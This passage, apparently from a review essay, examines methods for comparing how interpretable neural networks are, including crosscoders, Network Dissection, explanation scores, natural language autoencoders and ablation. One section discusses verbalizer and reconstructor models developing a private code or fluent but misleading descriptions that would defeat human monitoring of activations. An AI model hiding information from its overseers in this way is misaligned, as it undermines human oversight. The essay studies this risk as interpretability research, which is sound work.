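| Communist Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
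| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| COVID-19 origins | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Native American history | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Conservative views of opponents | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |

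Only the party-alignment feature appeared every time, though this depends on what counts as the same feature. In one of the 5% runs, the closest description covered authoritarian governments in general, with an emphasis on communist ones. The ordinary crosscoder's version ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an investigator who checked only the thousand most exclusive features would have missed it.

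Half of the features in the table appeared in only one of the three 5% runs, although the two models were the same each time. A list of exclusive features from a single run therefore depends partly on chance, which matters for any ranking.

### What the other exclusive features were

Most exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge this and recommend the method only as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. For each model, they asked Claude to pick the reserved features that might matter for safety or ideology. It chose 251 for Qwen, 351 for Llama, 185 for DeepSeek and 276 for GPT-OSS. The great majority concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking.

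Many of these topics appeared in both models' reserved parts. For example, Qwen and Llama each had reserved features for hacking, medical misinformation and psychological manipulation, and both refused similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The crosscoder may instead have split shared features in two, as ordinary crosscoders are known to do.

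Their breakdown of the reserved features comes closest to a direct comparison of interpretability. They counted a feature as interpretable if Claude, given a description of the feature, could correctly sort at least 16 of 20 texts into those that activated it and those chosen at random.

| Model | Active features | Active and interpretable | Share of all reserved features | Share of active features |
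|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 78.3% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 63.1% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 83.5% | 83.5% |

Qwen leads Llama by 15 percentage points when all reserved features are counted. More than half of this lead comes from features that never became active or stopped being active, which is a failure of the crosscoder's training, not a property of Llama. Among active features, the lead is under 7 points. This might reflect a real difference between the models, but the breakdown covers a single run, and features that both models actually share or that match nothing could account for it. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek differ by less than a point among active features.

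### A mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one

Differences between Llama and Qwen could come from their training data as well as their architectures. Chaudhari and colleagues avoided that problem by training their five-layer mixture-of-experts model and its ordinary (dense) counterpart on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. Their best crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variance and had 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

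Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the expert model's representations are more specialised and focused, while the dense model spreads information across broader features, but their results on how often the features are active suggest the opposite. The expert model's exclusive features were active more often than shared features, and the dense model's were active less often. A specialised feature, such as one for chemical formulas, should be active on few inputs. Frequent activity is more typical of a feature that responds to something broad or to several unrelated things, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in their crosscoders. Chaudhari and colleagues left the question of what the features respond to for future work, so nobody knows whether the 910 features are specialised, polysemantic or meaningless.

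The counts themselves depend on a generous definition of exclusivity. For each feature, Chaudhari and colleagues computed

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_dense‖ − ‖d_expert‖) / max(‖d_dense‖, ‖d_expert‖))

where ‖d_dense‖ and ‖d_expert‖ are the lengths of its decoder vectors in the two models. They counted the feature as dense-only if Δ was above 0.7 and as expert-only if it was below 0.3. If the dense decoder vector has length 1 and the expert one has length 0.6, Δ is 0.7. A "dense-only" feature can therefore have a decoder vector in the expert model that is almost 60% as long. Minder and colleagues, by comparison, required the shorter vector to be at most a fifth as long as the other.

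Features fall into three separate groups when researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version, but they did not here, so moving the cutoffs would change the counts. Chaudhari and colleagues also don't mention rescaling the activations. If they didn't, and the dense model's activation vectors were longer overall, more features would look dense-only.

In an ordinary crosscoder, many shared features had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity near zero between the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. However, the two models started from different random weights, so their axes need not correspond. For example, toy networks A and B carry the same two facts, a and b, on rotated axes. Both facts are fully shared, yet the cosine similarity between the networks' decoder vectors is 0.71 for a and −0.71 for b.

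To improve the crosscoder, Chaudhari and colleagues forced some features to have the same decoder vector in both models, which guaranteed those features a cosine similarity of about 1. Some of the other shared features had decoder vectors that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions in the two models. This is unlikely to be chance, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. One possible explanation is that the forced features add the same vector to both models when different vectors are needed, and other features correct the error by adding a vector to one model and subtracting it from the other. Such features would be artifacts of the crosscoder and might have no meaning in either model.

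### Transformers and state-space models

*Towards Universality* avoided crosscoders by training separate sparse autoencoders on the transformer Pythia-160M and the state-space model Mamba-130M. The two models had the same tokenizer and training data, and every autoencoder had 24,576 features. For each Pythia feature, the researchers searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. They then repeated the search with two controls:

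| Pythia's features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba's features | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia with a different random start | 0.76 |
| Features of a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Even two sets of autoencoders trained on the same model fall 0.19 short of perfect agreement. Changing the model's random initialization lowers average agreement by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only a further 0.02. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for a match. Still, most of the apparent difference between the two architectures would also appear between two models with the same architecture. Single units had almost no counterparts in the other model. The researchers got similar results when they compared Pythia with RWKV, a recurrent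 model.

The study also links matching to interpretability. GPT-4o rated how simple each Pythia feature was and how consistent its activating examples were. Features with near-perfect matches were mostly simple, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features matched less closely, even when the two matched features seemed to concern the same theme. Features whose best correlation was below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable, perhaps because they were noise from training. The features that seem unique to one network may therefore be among its least interpretable, and judging the network by them would be unfair.

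When the researchers searched in the other direction, Mamba's features had slightly better matches in Pythia than Pythia's had in Mamba. They attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of simple features. Simple features are easier to describe, so Mamba might get a higher average explanation score, but the average would partly reflect how many layers each model uses to recognise individual words.

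Both models can continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "B" after "A B … A". They combine and store information about the first "A" and "B", then retrieve it at the second "A". Mamba stores it one token later than expected. Replacing the state of Mamba's layer 17 with one from a text with a different "B" lowered the score of the correct answer by about 8 to 10 points on average, while doing the same to most other layers had little effect. Because this result comes from changing the activations, it is better evidence that the two models work alike than correlated features are.

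Nagaraj reports even closer agreement between Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, with 99.98% of Mamba's features "aligned" with a Pythia feature. Nagaraj scored pairs of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. Scores above 0.35 counted as aligned, a threshold Nagaraj chose after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.41 means that each is active on only about 58% of the tokens that activate the other.

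There was also no baseline for chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share p of tokens have an expected overlap of about

p/(2 − p)

which is 0.35 if p is 0.52. Nagaraj counted any value above zero as active and does not report how often that happened, so the near-perfect agreement might mean only that the features were active very often.

In the same study, Nagaraj hypothesizes that Mamba combines unrelated formatting in polysemantic features. The evidence is one pair of features. Pythia's responded to line breaks after times in tables, while Mamba's responded to those times as well as slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters. But Mamba's dictionary had 12,288 features and Pythia's had 32,768, and Nagaraj acknowledges that a smaller dictionary is less able to represent such patterns separately.

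Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, compared Mamba-130M with a GPT-2 model of similar size by disrupting the parts of each that seemed to store facts. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse, on nine kinds of fact, such as capital cities. Mamba's perplexity rose on all nine, by 46% to 475%, while GPT-2's fell on seven. They infer that Mamba concentrates its knowledge in relatively few places, which might make the knowledge easier to locate. However, they chose which parts of Mamba to disrupt by their sensitivity to a time-step setting that GPT-2 doesn't have, and the GPT-2 model had been trained on a different and much smaller dataset.

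An untrained network is a useful control for claims like these. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) first found that features of a small Mamba model identified rising, falling and sideways markets perfectly. However, the model's inputs included three quantities that helped define those labels, and its training had rewarded it for predicting them. After Roy and colleagues removed both advantages, the features scored 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.364 for features from an untrained Mamba and 0.435 for a simple classifier applied directly to the inputs. Comparing the original model with a transformer trained without the labels would have made Mamba seem far more interpretable, for reasons unrelated to its architecture.

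### Why counts can't rank the networks

Even a perfect count of exclusive features would measure how much two networks differ, not how well people can understand them. For example, 500 exclusive features would make a mole classifier easier to understand if they represented properties that dermatologists use, but not if they represented nameless pixel patterns.

A crosscoder gives both networks the same score on every feature they share, so counting only the interpretable features doesn't solve the problem. Each shared feature has one list of activations, and therefore one description and one explanation score, however clearly each network represents it. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders, reserved features made up only 5.3% of those available to describe a model, so Qwen's 15-point lead over Llama on its reserved features would come to about 0.8 points over all features. An investigator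 has to score each network's own units or features separately to find a difference in how clearly the two represent what they share.

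## Measuring how interpretable a network's activations are

To score two networks separately, an investigator has to decide what makes a unit or feature interpretable. Interpretability is best understood as how well a given explanation of a unit lets a particular reader predict when the unit is active. Suppose a unit in a mole classifier tracks how ragged the mole's border is. A dermatologist could predict its activations well from the explanation "irregular border", and a layperson less well, but neither could predict them from the explanation "skin colour".

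The main measures use different explanations and different readers:

| Measure | Explanation | Reader | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with labelled concepts | A label from a fixed list | A program | Compare the image regions that activate the unit with regions that people have labelled |
| Human forced choice | Example images | Crowd workers | Pick which of two new images activates the unit more |
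| Automated forced choice | Example images | An image-similarity model | Pick which of two new images activates the unit more |
| Explanation score | A short description | A language model | Pick out the texts that activate the unit |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | A language model trained for the task | Reconstruct a whole activation vector |

Interpretable activations need not be human-like, disentangled or sparse. A human-like network makes decisions, including mistakes, that resemble people's, but it could reach them through units that nobody can describe. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that image classifiers with more human-like decisions did not have more interpretable units.

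A layer is disentangled if its units correspond to the separate factors of a problem, though people may have no words for those factors. A layer or dictionary is sparse if few of its units or features are active on any one input, but those few can still be meaningless. A dictionary can also have clear features without being sparse. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that an explanation with a thousand active features would be unusable even if every feature had an obvious meaning.

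### Overlap with labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared image classifiers by checking their units against a list of 1,197 visual concepts, such as lamps, wheels, stripes and colours. They used a collection of images in which people had marked where most of these concepts appear, down to the pixel. For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
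2. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, and mark the regions above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked and labelled regions share by the total area that they cover together.
4. If the highest result is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the lamps cover 2,000 and the overlap is 300. The overlap divided by the combined area is 300/2,700, or about 0.11, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. The threshold is low enough that if both regions covered 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 would be enough. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

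In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. These designs date from 2012 to 2015, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest. It depends partly on layer width. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 units to 768 and simplified the layers after it, the network had detectors for many more concepts, although its accuracy fell slightly. ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units. Width can't explain the whole ranking, because GoogLeNet ranked below VGG despite having a wider last convolutional layer.

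The score also depends on the list of concepts. Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each label fitted the image patches that most activated a unit. Among units that people could interpret, the method's labels fitted 71% of those in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 37% of those in its first. Labels written by people fitted 91% and 82%, respectively. The list had too few simple colours and textures to describe the first layer.

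*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units passed the threshold even in ResNet, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. A network could therefore rank high among these networks even if most of its units had no label.

### Forced-choice tests

Zimmermann and colleagues used human participants to measure how interpretable the units in nine image classifiers are. For each unit, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two more images activated it more strongly. A unit's score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units, with 30 people judging each unit.

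When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. For every network, computer-generated images designed to activate a unit helped people less than photographs did.

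These results seem to conflict with the earlier ranking, in which ResNet was well ahead of GoogLeNet. One reason is that Bau and colleagues counted concepts in a whole layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units sampled from many layers. If one layer has eight times as many units as another, and a third of the units in each are clear, the larger layer could have detectors for many more concepts, but both would have the same average. The count is better for finding out how many concepts a network represents clearly, and the average is better for finding out how likely a randomly chosen unit is to make sense.

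The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units. The two test images came from the extremes of the unit's activations, and scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones. If a unit responds strongly to dogs' ears and moderately to car wheels, people could score well on the extreme images without knowing about the wheels, because no wheels would appear in them.

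Human tests are expensive. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) report in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* that this one cost $12,000. They replaced the participants with an image-similarity model that picks the test image most similar to any of the nine strongly activating examples. Its choices matched people's moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 (0.71 at best, where 0.5 is chance) but less well in later layers.

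In 2024 Roland Zimmermann, David Klindt and Wieland Brendel introduced a more accurate stand-in, the Machine Interpretability Score. It also compares each test image with the examples, and turns the difference in similarity into an estimated probability of a correct answer. They used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, a trend that nine models had been too few to establish. But the score could underrate a unit that responds to, say, kitchen equipment, because a person would quickly see the connection between a kettle and a chopping board even though they look nothing alike.

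### Explanation scores from language models

For language models, the usual measure is an explanation score. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a typical procedure. GPT-4o-mini reads the texts that most activate a neuron and writes a description, such as "terms from contract law". It then receives 20 new texts, of which 10 activate the neuron and 10 don't, and sorts them using only the description. If GPT-4o-mini picks out 8 of the 10 activating texts but also picks one of the others, it has sorted 17 of the 20 correctly, so the neuron's score is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

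The network's score is the average over 100 randomly chosen neurons. An ordinary small transformer scored 0.565, and a much wider one scored 0.667. A model of the same width that lets only a few neurons be active at once scored 0.866. The 95% confidence interval for the small transformer ran from 0.51 to 0.61. If two networks both had intervals of that size, the difference between their scores would have to be about 0.07 to clearly exceed sampling noise.

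In one variant, called detection, the language model decides whether a text contains a token that activates the feature. In another, fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In a third, simulation, it predicts the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Templeton and colleagues instead asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well activating texts fitted a feature's description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. This shows whether the feature activates on texts that don't fit its description, but not whether it fails to activate on some that do.

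The choice of test texts matters a great deal. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the description mentions only Socrates, the feature's score depends on how the investigator picks the 20 examples:

| Test examples | Likely score |
|---|---|
| 20 random tokens | 1.00, because neither topic appears and "inactive" is always correct |
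| 10 inactive, 5 about Socrates, 5 about Los Angeles | 0.75 |
| 10 inactive and 10 active, chosen in proportion to activation strength, if Socrates activates the feature nine times as strongly | 0.95 |

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower interpretability scores when the test used only randomly chosen fragments of text than when it also included the most activating ones, although the autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives. The choice of test text affects the scores, so two studies that chose their texts differently can't be used to rank the networks they examined.

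### Natural language autoencoders

Explanation scores treat units or features one at a time. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders instead test how much of a whole activation vector survives being put into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model under study:

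1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes up to about 500 tokens of text.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and outputs a vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its output closer to the original vector.

The score is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions explain. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. After full training on three Claude models, the scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

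The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the texts also contained many false statements. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a Korean historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

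Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation vector while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a similar system's descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear readouts of the activations were better at classifying them. A three-digit serial number would also identify one vector in 1,000 without explaining anything about it. The paraphrasing tests rule out such a crude code, but not a fluent description that helps the reconstructor and misleads a person.

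Reconstruction can improve while the text becomes less informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained these systems on the language model Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. In the first 100 rounds, the texts improved on every test. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answer to a math problem, and less useful for working out when a passage was written. The verbalizer may have replaced this information with details that helped reconstruction more.

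Ranking networks by these scores would be risky. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating their three models as a controlled comparison, because they gave them different amounts of training. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of variance explained, but its texts did best on four of the five tests of whether they contained known information. Each verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a more capable model may simply write better descriptions. Using the same outside model to describe both networks would remove this advantage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a second reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer, which makes it harder for descriptions in a private code to score well.

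### The same information in different units

Toy networks A and B carry the same two facts, a and b, but A has one unit for each fact and B has two units that mix them. Suppose an investigator scores each unit by its overlap with a fact, and counts a unit as on only for the inputs where its output is highest. A's first unit is on for the two inputs where a is true, so its overlap with a is 1, and its second unit matches b equally well. B's first unit is on only for the one input where both facts are true. Since a is true for that input and one other, the unit's overlap with a is 1/2. B's second unit is on only when a is true and b is false, so its best overlap is also 1/2.

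So A scores twice as high as B. If the list of concepts included "a and b" and "a without b", B would score 1 too, even though these labels describe only the inputs where its units activate most strongly.

Bau and colleagues ran the same comparison on a real network, AlexNet. They randomly rotated the axes of its last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, and repeated the test. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotation removed no information. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rotation also significantly reduced interpretability in a second network. Single units in these layers are therefore much easier to label than random directions, so training must have favoured the units' own axes.

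A sparse autoencoder would give A and B the same score. Rotating a layer's activations and the autoencoder's vectors together doesn't change the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty. The best dictionary for B is therefore a rotated copy of the best dictionary for A, and its features are active on the same inputs at the same strengths. The unit score is relevant for inspecting the network directly, and the feature score for inspecting it through a trained autoencoder.

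### Networks with random weights

Sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in the activations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies with random weights. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then described 100 features from each autoencoder and tried to identify the tokens that activated them.

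For the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. Features from this control scored close to chance.

Many of the random networks' features responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, and a feature that detects one word is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens with its entropy:

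H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, but in the random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that were both active on many different tokens and easy to describe.

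Other experiments have found clearer differences. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that chess differs because useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be as rare as individual words are in text. They concede that the scores for random networks may be accurate, since those networks do carry information about individual words. In that case, the test works properly but doesn't measure what the network has learned.

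Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network but randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting directions. Across several kinds of autoencoder, these restricted versions had an average interpretability score of 0.87 and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 0.90 and 85% for fully trained ones.

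In a test on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. High scores for both interpretability and reconstruction are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's actual features.

### Hidden polysemanticity

An average over features gives a rarely active feature the same weight as one that makes up much of every activation vector. Zhang and Wang measured each feature's dominance, its average share of the total feature activation on an input. In the autoencoders they tested, which had 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation.

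They also replaced the yes-or-no test with a ranking test. A language model receives the feature's description and three texts with low, medium and high activation, and must rank them by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. The first unit of toy network B shows why the ranking test is harder. It outputs 0 when neither fact is true, 0.71 when one is and 1.41 when both are. The description "both facts are true" separates the highest level from the other two, but doesn't help order those two.

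For 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared each correct description with one that swapped the high and medium levels. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, but on each yes-or-no test it scored higher for at most 22.

They applied the ranking test to more than 600 autoencoders. The language model ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap was larger for some designs, such as BatchTopK, which scored 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Two designs, Gated and JumpReLU, had no significant gap. A 2.3-point difference would not overturn a large lead, but Qwen and Llama differed by only about 7 points on active features, and on a less demanding test.

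Weighting can matter more when a few features dominate. Suppose a dictionary has 100 features, and ten of them account for half of the total activation. If those ten score 0.5 and the others score 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.86, but the average weighted by activation is 0.70. A second network whose features all score 0.8 would rank below the first on the ordinary average but above it on the weighted average.

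Dominant features were also more often near-duplicates. In one autoencoder, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" were active in mostly different places but had similar decoder vectors. Adding either vector to the model's activations had almost the same effect on its output. Both features would probably get good explanation scores, so a count of interpretable features might include the same direction twice.

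### Conditions for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, the two networks need dictionaries of the same size, with the same average number of active features per input. A larger dictionary can divide a broad feature into narrower ones that are easier to describe. Using the same number of features per unit is not enough. Heap and colleagues used 64 features per unit, which gave the smallest Pythia model 32,768 features and the largest 262,144. Scores rose with model size, and they suspect that the larger dictionaries were partly responsible.

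The autoencoders should also explain the same share of the variance in their networks' activations, because one that leaves out the complicated part may have clearer features as a result. Two autoencoders of the same size and sparsity will usually explain different shares, so an investigator can train each one at several levels of sparsity, as Korznikov and colleagues did with 80 to 320 active features, and compare the networks once at equal sparsity and once at equal variance explained. If the ranking changes, neither network is clearly more interpretable.

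The same language model should write and judge the descriptions for both networks, with the same instructions and the same rule for choosing test texts. The prompts should not reveal which network a feature came from. Repeating the test with a second judge would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge. Zhang and Wang did this for six autoencoders, with two models writing the descriptions and two judging them, and dominant features still scored lower on average.

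Each network also needs an untrained copy with the same architecture as a control. Suppose two trained networks score 0.85 and 0.80, while their untrained copies score 0.82 and 0.60. The first network has the higher score, but training added only 0.03 to it, compared with 0.20 for the second. The first network's lead could come entirely from its architecture and the words in the test texts.

Finally, the investigator should report everything the score leaves out, including features that are never active and features that were too hard to describe. In Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of features were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens when the dictionary had 1 million features, but about 65% were when it had 34 million. As with Qwen and Llama, the result can depend on whether the average includes inactive features. The unexplained variance matters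 just as much. If one network scores 0.85 on features that explain 65% of its variance, and another scores 0.80 on features that explain 85%, the unscored variance is large enough to reverse the ranking.

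## The difference between carrying information and relying on it

A good explanation score shows that people can tell what a feature responds to, but the network's output may not depend on that feature. An investigator therefore has to distinguish three claims: that someone can read a property from the activations, that the property accounts for much of their variance, and that changing it changes the output.

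The three can differ widely, as in toy network C, whose two units output 10a and b. Suppose C's later layers ignore a and answer "yes" whenever b is true.

| Fact | Readable from the activations | Share of variance | Answers that change if someone flips the fact in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | 100/101 (about 99%) | None |
| b | Yes | 1/101 (about 1%) | All |

Anyone who judged C by readouts and variance would conclude that it decides mainly by a, which has no effect on its answers.

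### Forming a representation and using it

Lee and colleagues find that research on linear representations often confuses the claim that a network represents information from its input in its activations with the claim that it uses that representation to produce its output. A network may form a representation without using it.

By their definition, the network has formed a linear representation of a property y if some matrix W and vector c give a sufficiently accurate readout:

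average over inputs x of loss(W·h(x) + c, y(x)) ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation vector and ε is the largest error the investigator will accept. The network uses the representation if altering it in the activations produces the corresponding change in the output. For example, if a mole classifier treats ragged borders as a warning sign, changing "ragged" to "smooth" in its activations should make it more likely to classify the mole as harmless. An unrelated change in the output would not count.

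Readouts can show only that a network's activations carry information, not that the network relies on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a boom in readouts between 2016 and 2019, which produced a rich catalogue of the information in activations.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that a single network can have readable information in its activations that it doesn't use, and can also rely on information that can't easily be read from them. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images, and it reached perfect accuracy. To test whether the network used the information at a given position, they ran it on two images and copied the activations at that position from the first run into the second, a technique called activation patching.

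In one experiment, the first image contained two objects and the second contained only one of them. The shared object looked the same in both images, but copying its middle-layer activations from the first image to the second changed the network's count from 1 to 2. Linear readouts recovered the total only poorly from these activations. In the final layers, readouts from the objects' positions were more than 90% accurate, but copying the activations there had no effect.

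The class token, which gathers information from the whole image, showed a similar mismatch. Readouts from it reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the count only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network is still moving information from the objects to the class token in the middle layers and has finished by the end. If so, an investigator who scored the objects' positions in the final layer would find easily readable counts that the network no longer needs.

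The middle-layer activations held only a rough version of the count. When the first image had four objects and the second had one, copying the shared object's activations raised the count to 2 at most. Lee and colleagues' definition of use would not cover this case well, because it applies only to representations that have already passed the readout test.

### Variance is a poor guide to importance

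In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists, and each fact determined exactly one output, so the two were equally important.

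The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each fact explained:

R² = 1 − Σ‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² / Σ‖h(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation vector with the average subtracted, and ĥ(x) is the best linear prediction of h(x) from the fact alone. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports figures of over 50% for the easy fact and around 5% for the hard one.

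Steering confirmed that the network relied on both facts. For each fact, the researchers subtracted the activations predicted when it was false from those predicted when it was true. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference reversed the network's answer about that fact on every input. The answer about the other fact stayed the same unless the change along the hard fact's direction was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller change than reversing the easy one, because the hard fact occupied less variance.

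Part of the gap arose because the networks normally learned the easy fact first. Training them on the hard fact first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Most of the rest arose because there are several ways to compute a hard fact, which spreads its variance over different intermediate results. Rare facts also took up less variance than common facts of equal difficulty. But the bias doesn't always favour what is easy. In one experiment with single objects, shape took up more variance than colour in ResNet image networks, although they learned colour faster.

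Two networks that compute the same thing can therefore divide their variance differently by accident of training, and any method that treats variance as importance may rank them wrongly. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two principal components with the most variance, a network's output was still perfectly accurate on the easy fact but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard fact improved only with at least four components. In representational similarity analysis, a network trained on both facts looked very similar to one trained only on the easy fact and very different from one trained only on the hard fact.

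Sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, because their training reduces squared reconstruction error and so favours features with high variance. Lampinen and colleagues compare the danger to searching under a streetlight, since the signals that are easiest to find may also be the simplest to interpret. An autoencoder could find only the easy part of what a network relies on and still get excellent explanation scores for that part. If one of two networks relies more on difficult facts, the error would overstate that network's interpretability more.

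A system can rely on information that no simple readout can find. Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case, in which a computer calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Nothing suggests that ordinary networks work this way, but the example shows that a failed readout does not prove that a network ignores a property.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

The three usual tests of reliance change a feature's activation or estimate the effect of changing it. Ablation removes the feature. If the feature has strength f and decoder vector d, the investigator replaces the activation vector h with h − fd and runs the remaining layers. Steering adds a multiple of d to h instead. Attribution calculates the slope of the output with respect to f, which shows how much the output would change if f changed slightly.

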